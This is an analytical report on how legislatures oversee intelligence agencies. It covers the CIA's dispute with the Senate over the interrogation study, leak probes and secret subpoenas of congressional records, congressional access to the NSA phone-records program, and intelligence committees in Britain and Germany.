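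Until April 2013, a flaw in the search tool let users into files they were not supposed to see. But Buckley found no evidence that the staff had deliberately exploited the flaw before the CIA confronted them about documents they should not have had, according to the national security blog post *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (emptywheel, 2015). In November 2012, a committee aide had even warned the CIA that the tool was indexing the staff's own work.

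Brennan then appointed an accountability board to decide whether to discipline the five employees. Former senator Evan Bayh led it, and three of its five members were CIA officers. The board rejected most of Buckley's conclusions and recommended no punishment. It pointed out that each time the committee's staff logged in, they accepted a warning that they had "no expectation of privacy". CIA employees had often looked for documents on the committee's side of the network, sometimes because the staff asked them to. The lawyers had told colleagues to avoid the committee's own work, and security officers had read only five emails, none of them substantive.

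The two verdicts depended on the missing agreement. In its fuller report, *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), the CIA Office of Inspector General concluded that the 2009 letters had created a "common understanding" that only technicians would enter the committee's drives, and only to run the network. The board found no such understanding for cases of a suspected security breach.

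The board was right that the terms were vague, and the CIA had a duty to protect a network containing the real names of its officers and sources. But officials who suspected a breach could have asked Feinstein about it before searching. They also knew that the drives held the committee's own work. *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* (2014) notes that the CIA had told a court that this work was "the property of the Committee".

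Buckley was also better placed to be impartial than a board the director had chosen. After the Iran-contra affair, Congress created an independent CIA inspector general in 1989, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The law also requires the inspector general to keep the intelligence committees informed of serious problems, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

### What Republicans and the CIA disputed

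The study concluded that the brutal techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about them. In *Minority Views*, six Republicans on the committee (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) objected to the study's methods and conclusions, although they described their work as a critique and not a separate investigation.

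The best argument against the study was that its staff had not interviewed the people involved. In August 2009 the attorney general reopened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, and CIA employees facing possible prosecution were unlikely to talk. Republicans withdrew from the study soon afterward. Prosecutors closed the inquiry without charges in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study. The minority thought the staff should have used that time for interviews. The Democrats answered that they had records of interviews by the inspector general and others.

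Without interviews, the staff had a harder time judging what officials believed or intended. This matters less for the finding that the CIA's descriptions of the program did not match its own cables, because the staff could check that by comparing documents.

The CIA accepted some of the study's criticisms but denied that it had systematically misled anyone. In a statement carried by East Idaho News' *CIA Pushes Back on Assertion That It Overstated Intelligence from Detention Program*, Brennan said that interrogations of detainees who underwent the techniques had produced intelligence that helped "thwart attack plans, capture terrorists, and save lives". His statement does not show that the techniques produced the intelligence, since the same prisoners might have talked without them. Brennan conceded at a press conference two days after the study's release that it was unknowable whether the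 techniques were the cause.

Critics also called the study partisan, and only one Republican voted for it in 2012. But party rivalry poorly explains Feinstein's persistence, since she was opposing an administration of her own party. The Panetta review would be the best evidence because CIA employees wrote it, but the agency has refused to release it, so outsiders can't check Feinstein's account of it.

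### The fight over redactions

On April 3, 2014, the committee voted 11 to 3 to seek the release of the study's summary and findings. President Obama let the CIA lead the declassification review, so the agency had the first say over which criticisms of it the public could read. When the review ended in August, the administration said that more than 85 percent of the summary was unredacted. Feinstein replied that the redactions included key facts supporting the findings.

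The hardest dispute was over pseudonyms. The staff had replaced CIA officers' names with false ones, which let readers see when the same officer had made several bad decisions. The CIA wanted to black out the pseudonyms too, fearing that someone could identify the officers. Republicans won the Senate in November and would take over the committee in January, which put the Democrats under pressure to compromise. They gave up most of the pseudonyms but recovered other text, and released the summary on December 9 with about 7 percent redacted. Republicans published their dissent the same day, and the CIA released its own response.

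The Senate Intelligence Committee (2014) notes in its foreword to the summary that the full study, by then more than 6,700 pages long, remained classified. Feinstein had sent copies to executive agencies, hoping officials would learn from it. In January 2015 Richard Burr, the new chairman, asked the administration to return them. The public summary still had an effect. That June the Senate voted 78 to 21 to limit all government interrogators to the Army's methods, and the limit became law.

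### Why the committee broke with the agency

Feinstein's determination mattered, but the study had really begun under Rockefeller. The destruction of the tapes helped because it gave members of both parties reason to distrust the agency. The vote to begin the study would probably have been much closer than 14 to 1 if the only issue had been whether the techniques were right.

The change from briefings to documents was probably the most important cause. CIA officials had briefed committee leaders on the program since 2002 and the whole committee since 2006, but those briefings had not led to an investigation like this one. After two aides read the cables, nearly every member voted for a full review. The committee also let a small team work on one subject for years. The team's leader, Daniel Jones, had come from the FBI, so he knew intelligence work without having spent his career at the CIA.

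The committee's task was also easier because the program had already ended. Obama had banned the techniques in January 2009, so an investigation could not interrupt an operation, and no one could blame the committee's members for an attack that the program might have prevented. The study was adversarial oversight, but it came too late to protect any of the prisoners.

A committee that wants to do this sooner needs the right to read original records while a program is running, and enough staff to sample them. Congress could require agencies to preserve those records and give the committee copies that officials cannot withdraw. The CIA would reasonably worry about security, since storing millions of sensitive pages in a second place gives spies another target. A secure site run by the committee's own technicians would reduce that risk. A signed agreement should settle in advance who investigates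 a suspected breach, and nobody whose conduct the committee is studying should decide whether to report the committee's staff to prosecutors.

### Leak inquiries and secret subpoenas

The executive branch can also put pressure on overseers by investigating leaks. In June 2002 the House and Senate Intelligence Committees were jointly investigating the failures before September 11 when CNN reported that the National Security Agency had intercepted two messages on the eve of the attacks, including one that said "tomorrow is zero hour", but had not translated them until September 12. Vice President Dick Cheney complained to the committees' chairmen, Bob Graham and Porter Goss, who asked the Justice Department to find who had leaked the information.

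FBI agents questioned nearly all 37 members of the two committees and dozens of staff. They asked whether members would take polygraph tests, and most refused. The agents also asked senators for phone records and calendars. Graham and Goss thought the committees had to show they took secrecy seriously, and the administration argued that the leak had exposed how the NSA gathered intelligence. Senator John McCain objected that the FBI was compiling files on the people investigating it. Investigators eventually focused on Senator Richard Shelby, who denied leaking. Prosecutors did not charge him, and the Senate Ethics Committee dropped the matter in 2005.

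The polygraph requests were made openly, so members could refuse. In 2017 and 2018, prosecutors investigating other leaks sought records from phone and internet companies instead. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024) found that prosecutors had demanded the communications records of 2 members of Congress, Schiff and Swalwell, and 43 people who had been congressional staff when the leaked stories appeared. Of the staff, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 worked for Republicans and 2 held nonpartisan posts.

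Nearly all the demands were for records of who contacted whom and when, not the contents, but such records can still identify a whistleblower. Prosecutors obtained 40 court orders, some lasting up to four years, that forbade companies to tell their customers about the demands. They used standard wording in the applications and did not tell judges that the accounts belonged to people in Congress. Prosecutors renewed one order in August 2021 even after deciding that the former aide they had focused on was probably not the leaker. They never charged anyone with the leaks.

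The department's defense is that leaks can endanger lives and that people who work in Congress are not immune from prosecution. The inspector general found no evidence of political motives among the career prosecutors. William Barr, who became attorney general in 2019, said nobody had briefed him on the decision to seek the two members' records, according to the ABA Journal.

The investigation could deter oversight even if the motives behind it were honest. Prosecutors suspected most of the aides only because they had seen the secret, as their jobs required, shortly before a newspaper published it. Aides who want to avoid such an inquiry therefore have a reason not to read classified files. Empower Oversight (2024), a group that supports whistleblowers, says its founder, Jason Foster, was one of these aides. He was then leading investigations for Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman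 of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Justice Department policy protected reporters more than it protected Congress. Prosecutors had to exhaust other sources before seeking reporters' records, so they sought congressional records about three years before they sought reporters' records. The department tightened its rules on congressional records in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors now need approval from its Public Integrity Section, must alert the attorney general's office, and must tell the judge when a secrecy order would keep a member of Congress or an aide from learning that their records were sought. A later attorney general could change these rules without asking Congress because they are department policy.

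### Republican senators' phone records

Republicans made similar complaints about Jack Smith, the special counsel who investigated Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election. His team obtained records of several Republican senators' calls around January 6, 2021, under orders that barred the phone companies from telling them. The National Archives also gave Smith messages between lawmakers and the Trump administration. Deese (2026), in *Jack Smith team reviewed texts involving 44 lawmakers*, reported that the team had apparently bypassed a filter team, which screens out privileged material.

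Senator Marsha Blackburn sued Smith in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026), her complaint alleges that he targeted her for her politics and hid from the judge that the records belonged to a legislator. It also alleges that Verizon handed over her records, while Smith's team dropped a similar subpoena to AT&T after the company objected. Smith told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had followed the law and needed secrecy because Trump had a history of interfering with investigations, including by threatening witnesses.

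Smith had a stronger reason to seek specific records than the leak prosecutors did, because Trump and his allies had tried to influence Congress that day. But Blackburn sits on the Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department, and she could not challenge a subpoena she did not know about. If her account of the two companies is right, a senator's privacy depended partly on which phone company she used.

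### Clearances and contact with Congress

The executive branch can also take away the clearances that committee aides need. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. One was Maher Bitar, an aide to Senator Schiff and formerly the House Intelligence Committee's top lawyer. Gabbard said the officials had abused the public's trust by politicizing or leaking intelligence. Critics called the revocations retaliation and complained that she had published no evidence against most of the 37.

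An aide in this position has little recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court gave the executive branch wide discretion over clearances. Congress could set up an independent panel to hear appeals from its own staff, though presidents would probably resist letting the panel overrule them.

Officials can also limit whom overseers talk to. In September 2025 the Pentagon canceled a visit by Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chairman, to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, after the far-right activist Laura Loomer attacked the visit online. The next month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military and civilian staff to clear their official dealings with Congress through his legislative affairs office. The Pentagon said this would make its answers more accurate and consistent. That aim is fair for formal testimony, but a committee also learns from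 unscheduled conversations with people who run programs, and such an order gives the secretary's office a chance to block those conversations. Gabbard's two brief suspensions of intelligence reports to Congress similarly limited written information.

### What the Speech or Debate Clause protects

The Constitution's main protection for legislators is the Speech or Debate Clause, under which members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. Courts have extended it to other legislative acts, such as votes and committee reports. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put the rest in the hearing's public record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected Gravel, and that it also protected his aide when the aide was helping with legislative work. It did not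 protect their arrangement with a private publisher.

A senator could therefore have read the interrogation study aloud in the Senate without going to prison. In November 2014, Mark Udall, a Democrat on the committee who had just lost re-election, refused to rule this out. His refusal gave the White House another reason to settle the redactions. The day after the summary came out, he described parts of the Panetta review in a floor speech.

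The clause gives members less protection outside the chamber. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Representative LaMonica McIver could not use it to get charges dismissed over a confrontation with federal agents during an oversight visit to an immigration detention center. In 2023 another appeals court allowed a limited search of Representative Scott Perry's phone, holding that the clause did not cover some of his messages about the 2020 election. As Roll Call notes, the Supreme Court has not settled how far that protection extends.

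Members also can't invoke the clause against a search they don't know about. A law requiring companies to notify a chamber's lawyers before handing over members' or aides' records would help, as long as a judge could delay that notice only after learning whose records they were. Prosecutors could still pursue a legislator who had committed a crime, but someone could argue for Congress before prosecutors read the records.

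Courts are unlikely to use the clause to restore a canceled briefing or an aide's clearance. It also doesn't protect members from their own chamber. Schiff and Swalwell, for example, lost their House committee seats in 2023. A senator who disclosed a secret on the floor would be safe from prosecution, but under S.Res. 400 the Ethics Committee could recommend censure, removal from the Intelligence Committee or expulsion from the Senate.

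## Telephone records and what other legislators were allowed to read

Legislators outside a committee might still object to a secret program that the committee has come to accept, provided they can find out what the program does. The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records is a good test of this, because the executive branch wanted every member of Congress to have the chance to read about it before renewal votes in 2010 and 2011. Congress renewed it both times. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program to journalists, and within two months the House came close to ending it.

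Phone companies gave the NSA the date, time, length and numbers of "substantially all" the calls they handled, including calls within the United States, according to a classified paper that the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) sent to Congress. The records did not include what callers said. The NSA kept them for five years, and analysts could look up a number only if they reasonably suspected it was linked to certain foreign groups. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The secret surveillance court accepted that everyone's records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need.

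### Five pages in a secure room

The Intelligence and Judiciary Committees of both chambers learned about the program through hearings, briefings and visits to the NSA. Officials wrote a short classified paper for other legislators in December 2009, and both intelligence committees invited them to read it before the 2010 vote. Officials sent an updated five-page version in February 2011.

Members could read the paper only in the committee's offices, with committee staff watching. They could not copy it and had to leave their notes behind. Their personal aides could not see it.

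The Senate committee offered the 2011 paper to all senators, but the House committee, chaired by Mike Rogers, never passed it on to House members. *The Washington Post* revealed this in an article that Equipo Nizkor republished as *House panel withheld document on NSA surveillance program from members* (2013). A spokeswoman would not say whether the committee had voted to withhold the paper or Rogers had decided alone. She said the committee had instead invited all members to classified briefings that covered everything in the paper in more detail and let them ask questions.

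Representative Justin Amash, a Republican first elected in 2010, said the briefings were "like a game of 20 questions". He added, "If you don't know about the program, you don't know what to ask about." Rogers acknowledged that "very few members" had used the briefings (Romm, 2013, *Intelligence oversight has some limits in Congress*).

The omission could have changed the result of the 2011 renewal vote. emptywheel's *65 2010 House Freshmen Re-Authorized PATRIOT with No Notice of Section 215* counted 65 first-term representatives who voted for the renewal without having had a chance to read either paper. It passed 250 to 153, so it would have failed if 49 of them had voted no. Many would presumably have voted for it anyway, and other votes suggest that the paper would have changed few minds.

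| Vote | What most members could learn beforehand | Result | Share voting to keep the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, February 2010 | Classified paper | Renewed, 315–97 | 76% |
| Senate, May 2011 | Classified paper | Renewed, 72–23 | 76% |
| House, May 2011 | Classified briefings | Renewed, 250–153 | 62% |
| House, July 2013 | Press reports and published documents | Kept, 217–205 | 51% |

Support was highest where members had been offered the paper, but the paper may not be the reason. The renewals also covered other surveillance powers, and the 2010 election brought in Republicans who distrusted the government more. Still, there is no sign that offering the paper turned members against the program.

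Probably few of them read it. Nobody has published a count, but when the House passed an intelligence bill in 2006, only a dozen or so of the 327 members who voted for it had read its classified parts, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Psst, It’s Classified. Don’t Read It Before You Vote*. Some feared that if they read the secrets, they could no longer argue freely about the subject, in case they let something slip. "Either way, you're flying blind," said Representative Russ Carnahan. Even after Snowden's disclosures, only 47 of 100 senators came to a classified briefing on the NSA in June 2013, as TheBlaze's *Intel Chiefs Hold Classified Briefing on NSA Snooping* (2013) reported. (It was on a Thursday afternoon before Father's Day weekend.)

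Members who did read the paper got the executive branch's version. Officials described "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors" that they were fixing. But a surveillance court judge had written in March 2009 that the rule limiting which numbers analysts could look up had "never functioned effectively".

The same thing happened in 2012, before Congress renewed Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications. The court had ruled that the NSA was unlawfully collecting some Americans' messages, and had faulted it for "a substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a program. Romm found that the paper for members described the episode in one technical paragraph and omitted the rebuke. The House committee's leaders would not say whether they had told colleagues the paper existed.

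Offering these papers still gave officials a legal argument. In 2013 the Obama administration argued that the phone program was legal partly because Congress had received notice of it and then renewed the law unchanged. Officials had used the Gang of Eight's silence in much the same way, but this argument relied on the silence of all of Congress, including members who had never received the notice.

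### Warning without disclosing

Two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, objected to the program for years before Snowden disclosed it. They could not describe it in public without breaking Senate rules, so they said that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act in a way Americans would be "stunned to learn" about. They also urged other senators to read the classified paper.

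The Speech or Debate Clause would have protected the two senators if they had revealed what they knew in a speech on the Senate floor. The journalist Glenn Greenwald therefore overstated the legal danger when he complained, in an article carried by Common Dreams (2013), that they had concealed it because the law barred them from revealing it. But they could have lost their committee seats, and with them the access they needed to find later problems.

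Their warnings helped prompt *The New York Times* to sue in 2011 for the secret interpretation, but a judge let the government withhold it. Because the warnings left out what the government was doing, voters could do little with them.

At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier and gave him a chance to correct the answer afterward. Clapper did not correct it until after Snowden's disclosures, when he said he had answered in the "least untruthful manner", as The Washington Times (2013) reported. He later apologized and said he had been thinking of a different program.

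The other members of the committee had access to the information that showed Clapper was wrong, but none corrected him in public. Secrecy rules made that difficult, but the committee could have pressed him privately to correct the record or voted to start the disclosure process.

### The House vote of July 2013

On July 24, 2013, Amash and John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, offered an amendment to a defense spending bill to end the bulk collection. It failed 205 to 217. Republicans opposed it 134 to 94, and Democrats supported it 111 to 83, although the president, a Democrat, opposed it.

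The roll call in *NSA critics lose in House, but show strength* (Dupree, 2013) shows that the House Intelligence Committee voted very differently from the rest of the House. All 12 of its Republicans and 7 of its 9 Democrats opposed the amendment. Only Adam Schiff and Ed Pastor supported it. The rest of the House voted for it, 203 to 198, so the committee's votes defeated the amendment and preserved the program it oversaw.

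Members without clear access to the evidence were right to doubt the chairman's claim about the phone program, even though the committee may have known things they didn't. Rogers told the House that the program had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times, according to Roll Call's *Amash NSA Push Falls Just Short After Spirited Debate* (2013). But the NSA's figure of 54 covered Section 702 as well as the phone records, and not all of the cases were attacks. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to the secret files, reported that it could not identify a single threat to the United States where the phone program had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

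Access to secrets did not by itself make members defend the program. The House Judiciary Committee had also received briefings, and its members favored the amendment by about two to one. But they were not responsible for helping the NSA do its work, and the committee also attracts people who care about civil liberties.

The same day, the House voted 409 to 12 for an amendment by Mike Pompeo, an Intelligence Committee member, to stop the NSA from intentionally targeting Americans. The Hill's *House rejects effort to curb NSA surveillance powers, 205-217* quotes Jerrold Nadler's objection that the amendment would do nothing about misuse of Section 215. The amendment let members vote for privacy without changing the phone program.

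Steven Aftergood, who follows government secrecy, doubted that a program could last long with 49 percent of the House against it. He was right, although the program took two years to end. In October 2013 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept the collection with some new limits. The House Judiciary Committee instead worked on the USA Freedom Act, which ended it. The committee's *04.30.15 Markup Transcript* (2015) records the bill's supporters acknowledging that Snowden had revealed the program to the public.

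Congress passed the act that June, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. Under the act, phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need court approval to get those connected to a specific number. A federal appeals court had ruled in May that Section 215 did not authorize the bulk program, and the section was expiring, so the program's supporters could not keep it going by doing nothing.

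### Asking the committee for permission

After Snowden's disclosures, some representatives asked to read the original documents. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, wrote to the House committee four times between June 25 and July 23, 2013, mostly asking for court rulings. The committee had not answered before the vote. "How can I responsibly vote on a program I know very little about?" he asked. He eventually saw some material, but his spokesperson said it took more than 100 days to get permission.

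Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, did get an answer from Rogers, who told him the committee had refused his request by voice vote. The committee's senior Democrat, Dutch Ruppersberger, told Grayson he knew nothing about any such vote. When Grayson's staff asked how each member had voted, the committee replied that the transcript was classified. It also warned Grayson's office to stop giving colleagues NSA slides that *The Guardian* had already published.

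Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the committee, defended the refusals at a public meeting that August, saying that Grayson and Griffith were "not cleared" and that giving them access might compromise security, according to The Intercept's *In New Video, Congressman Explains Why His Fellow Lawmakers Couldn’t Be Trusted* (2015). But members of Congress don't need clearances. Grayson thought the committee's Republicans were punishing him for discussing the *Guardian* stories on the House floor. In October 2013 the committee refused him intelligence on Syria. In December 2014 it refused to let him read 28 secret pages of Congress's inquiry into the September 11 attacks, although some of his colleagues had already read them (Christensen, 2014).

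In January 2014, six representatives looked elsewhere for information and met privately with Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had seen some of Snowden's documents, to learn what the NSA was doing. In *Today I Briefed Congress on the NSA*, Schneier (2014) found it strange that they had to ask him.

House members must still apply to the committee for access. Under rules it has long used, the committee considers how sensitive the information is, how likely the applicant is to disclose it, and whether the applicant's other committees deal with the subject. It can refuse, agree in part or offer the information in another form. The committee must now decide by recorded vote, which would make it harder for each member to avoid responsibility for refusing another request like Grayson's. The committee adopted its present rules in early 2025, and Legis1 reports that it met in March 2026 to consider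 amending them.

Senators outside the Senate committee usually have easier access, because its members can share most of its material with colleagues. The committee must record who receives its secret material, and recipients may discuss it only in a closed session of the Senate. In 2013 an aide told Romm that the committee would show the surveillance court's 2011 ruling to any senator who asked.

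The chambers also differ on clearances for personal staff. In 2021, Senate leaders began letting each senator have one personal aide cleared for Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that covered the phone program. The House still bars representatives' personal aides from holding that clearance.

### The same pattern with Section 702

The House Intelligence Committee has also defended Section 702 against members who wanted to limit it. In 2019 the House rejected limits on the program by 253 votes to 175 (Common Dreams, 2019). Schiff, who had voted to end the phone program in 2013, opposed the limits as the committee's chairman. His new position might have changed his view, but the programs also differ. Section 702 is aimed at foreigners abroad, and there is much better evidence that it produces useful intelligence.

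In February 2024, while the House was arguing over Section 702, the committee voted 23 to 1 to let every representative read intelligence about a new Russian military capability. Some members suspected Chairman Mike Turner of trying to frighten them into supporting the surveillance program. Whatever his motive, the committee had shown that it could open a secret file to the whole House in days, whereas Griffith had waited more than three months.

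That April, the House rejected the amendment requiring warrants on a tie vote and adopted a proposal from the committee's leaders to make more kinds of companies help with surveillance. The leaders wanted to close a gap in the law that the surveillance court had identified in a partly secret ruling. The public version did not identify the kind of company involved, so most members could not judge whether the new wording was broader than necessary. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's chairman, conceded that the wording could have been better drafted and promised to narrow it later.

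Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years, which forced another debate in 2026. Expiry dates help legislators outside the committee because a program's supporters need their votes to renew it.

### Leaks and the value of outsiders

Some people think wider access is too dangerous. Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told The Washington Times that there were people in Congress he would not brief if he ran an intelligence agency. If each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, telling 500 more legislators would create about a 39 percent chance that at least one of them leaks. That risk would be far too high for the identity of a spy or the date of a raid, and the extra readers could add little.

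The risk is easier to justify for a program that lasts for years and affects most of the public. More than a million Americans hold Top Secret clearances, and one of them, a contractor, exposed the phone program. No legislator is known to have leaked the papers between late 2009 and June 2013, though this is weak evidence if hardly anyone read them. The program also continued for more than two years after the public learned of it. Officials said the disclosures had helped terrorists avoid surveillance, but they evidently still thought the collection was worth having.

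Legislators outside the committee have an advantage because they never approved the program and do not depend on the agency for their standing, but they also have less time and expertise than committee members. The debate in 2013 was public, so constituents could ask them how they had voted. A member who reads a classified paper alone does not face that question and has much less reason to take on the NSA.

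So an invitation to read an agency's summary is a weak safeguard. Congress could instead give every member the right to read the main court rulings and audits on any lasting program several weeks before voting on it. Each member could choose one cleared aide to read them too. The committee could still withhold the names of sources and the phone numbers under surveillance. Griffith did not need those details to decide whether the government should collect everyone's call records.

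## Committees in Britain, Germany and Canada

In the United States, party leaders choose the members of the intelligence committees. In Britain the prime minister and Parliament choose them together, in Germany a majority of the whole legislature chooses them, and in Canada the prime minister chooses them almost alone. These three countries have parliamentary systems, in which the head of government normally leads a majority in the main chamber. A head of government with a majority rarely faces a committee run by another party, as an American president can, so the rules for choosing members matter even more in these countries.

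### Who chooses Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies) and several intelligence units inside government departments. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, which created the committee, the prime minister appointed all nine members and picked the chair, after consulting the leader of the opposition. The research project GUARDINT includes the act in its collection of surveillance laws.

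The *Justice and Security Act 2013* split this power. The prime minister still nominates the members, but each house of Parliament appoints its own, and the members elect the chair. Parliament can reject a nominee but can't appoint anyone the prime minister hasn't nominated.

The prime minister also kept a good deal of control over the committee's work. Members may examine a particular operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks them to, or if officials volunteer the information. They must send every report to the prime minister before publication and remove anything the prime minister considers harmful to the agencies' work. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), members mark each cut in the published report with asterisks, and if they reject a redaction that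 an agency considers vital, the agency's head must argue for it in person.

### The election of July 2020

Five of the nine members appointed in July 2020 were Conservatives, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson's government reportedly wanted one of them, the former minister Chris Grayling, as chair. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, stood against him. The four opposition members backed Lewis, who voted for himself and won five to four.

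The Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary party the same day. A government source accused him of working with Labour for his own advantage. Lewis answered that he had never promised to vote for Grayling, and that the 2013 Act had deliberately taken the choice of chair away from the prime minister.

Losing the whip can end an MP's career, because the party may refuse to let the member stand as its candidate again. But Lewis kept the chair. Grayling left the committee in August, the party took Lewis back in December, and he remained chair until 2024. Under the 1994 law, Johnson could have appointed Grayling chair himself. Mike Turner had no such protection in 2025, when the Speaker of the U.S. House removed him from the Intelligence Committee without a vote.

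The election worked only because Johnson had nominated someone willing to defy him. A more careful prime minister could nominate five loyal members and let them vote freely.

### The Russia report

In October 2019, the previous committee, chaired by the Conservative Dominic Grieve, had sent Johnson a report on Russian interference. Johnson had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved early the next month for an election. The government said the checks normally took longer, while Grieve said the agencies had already approved the text. Johnson cleared it in December, after winning the election, but by then there was no committee to publish it. The new members published it on July 21, 2020, six days after electing Lewis. They criticized the government for not trying to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

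A prime minister who can't choose the chair can still delay oversight by nominating members slowly. Britain had no committee for about eight months in 2019 and 2020, and again from May 30 to December 16, 2024. The second gap interrupted the final checks on a report about Iran that members had finished in November 2023. New governments are busy, which could explain both gaps, but a legal deadline for nominations would remove any temptation to delay.

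### Two accounts of the treatment of detainees

The committee has investigated the same subject under both sets of rules. In 2005 and 2007 it examined what British intelligence officers knew about the mistreatment of prisoners held by the United States and other allies. It also examined rendition, the transfer of prisoners between countries outside normal legal procedures. It found a few problems with interviews but no evidence that the agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", in which the prisoner faces a real risk of torture.

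In June 2018 the committee, then under Grieve, published two reports, one covering 2001 to 2010. For those years, the committee found 232 cases in which British officers had kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign partners after they knew or suspected that a prisoner was being mistreated. In 198 more, they had received intelligence from prisoners they knew or should have suspected had been mistreated. In 28 cases they had suggested or planned renditions, or agreed to ones that others proposed, and in three cases they had paid or offered to pay toward a rendition.

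The committee seems to have missed so much the first time mostly because it had not seen the files. Before 2013, the heads of the agencies could decline to hand over sensitive material, and court cases brought by a former Guantánamo prisoner, Binyam Mohamed, later turned up MI5 documents that the committee had never received. Since the 2013 Act, only a minister can refuse, and for the 2018 reports the committee went through about 40,000 original documents. The US Senate's interrogation study similarly began with staff reading cables instead of listening to briefings.

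Choosing their own chair may also have made members bolder, but it's impossible to separate that effect from the other changes. The events were long past, journalists and judges had exposed many of them, and the Labour government of the time had been out of office for eight years.

The 2018 inquiry was also incomplete. Prime Minister Theresa May would not let the committee question officers who had been junior at the time. Members decided they could not run a credible inquiry on those terms, so they stopped, published what they had and told the public why.

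### Staff employed by a department under oversight

The British committee's staff are civil servants employed by the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work. This became awkward in 2013, when the committee began overseeing two intelligence units in that department. The government agreed that the staff should move out and promised safeguards in the meantime. The committee says these promises "have been completely ignored in recent years".

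The annual report gives the figures:

| | 2013 or 2014 | Latest figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff posts | 15.1 | 9 |
| Committee budget | £1.84 million | £1.363 million |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation staff | just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat staff | just over 100 | more than 233 |
| Yearly spending by all the bodies overseen | | £3 billion higher |

The two organizations in the table are the ones inside the Cabinet Office, so the department had more than doubled its own intelligence staff while cutting the number of people who checked on them. Members reported that poor resources and interference had at times left them unable to do their statutory job. Shortly before the 2024 election, the deputy prime minister agreed to 15 extra posts, but officials had not acted on this when Parliament dissolved.

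The government has also let the committee's remit shrink. Since 2018 it has spread security work across ordinary departments, but it has not updated the 2013 memorandum listing the bodies that the committee oversees. The unit that screens foreign takeovers for security risks is now in the Cabinet Office, but the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which cannot routinely handle classified papers, is responsible for scrutinizing it. A government can therefore take a program away from its cleared overseers without amending any law, by giving the work to a new team.

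Lord Beamish, the Labour peer whom members elected chair in December 2024, warned publicly of an "oversight crisis" in May 2025, as reported in The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*. His complaint led to a meeting between the prime minister and the committee later that year, the first since December 2014, and then to an increase in the committee's budget. Beamish told the House of Lords in February 2026 that talks about moving the staff out of the Cabinet Office were continuing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026). When Lewis took up the same cause in the Commons, the minister Darren Jones replied only that the government was considering it.

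The Cabinet Office made the last cut, to £1.363 million, in April 2025, nine months after Labour took power. Beamish blamed the previous Conservative government for the cuts, but officials who dislike being overseen stay in their jobs when governments change.

On February 4, 2026, the House of Commons demanded government papers concerning Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, and gave the Intelligence and Security Committee a new role in reviewing them. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) records that in March members considered one proposed redaction and directed that it be made. Members could decide what to withhold from the public in those papers, but the prime minister still has the final say on what is withheld from the committee's own reports.

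### Germany's powers of investigation

Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel belongs to the Bundestag, the main chamber of the federal parliament. It began in 1956, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer started briefing a few trusted members without a legal basis, according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2025). A 1978 law replaced that group with a formal commission, which the Bundestag strengthened in 1999 and again in 2009, when it also wrote the panel into the constitution.

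On paper the panel can investigate more freely than the British committee. The government must tell it about the agencies' general activities and any events of special importance. Members can inspect files, enter agency buildings and question employees, and employees can bring complaints to the panel without going through their superiors. Since 2017 a standing commissioner, a senior official with a staff of investigators, has carried out inquiries on the panel's instructions. The commissioner works for the Bundestag, so the agencies and ministries can't cut the commissioner's budget or block hires. The government may still withhold some information, including its internal deliberations and material it has no right to pass on.

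The panel used these powers after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. A group of its members examined the search terms that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had been using for its own surveillance. In 2016 the panel published its findings and criticized the BND for spying on European Union and NATO partners.

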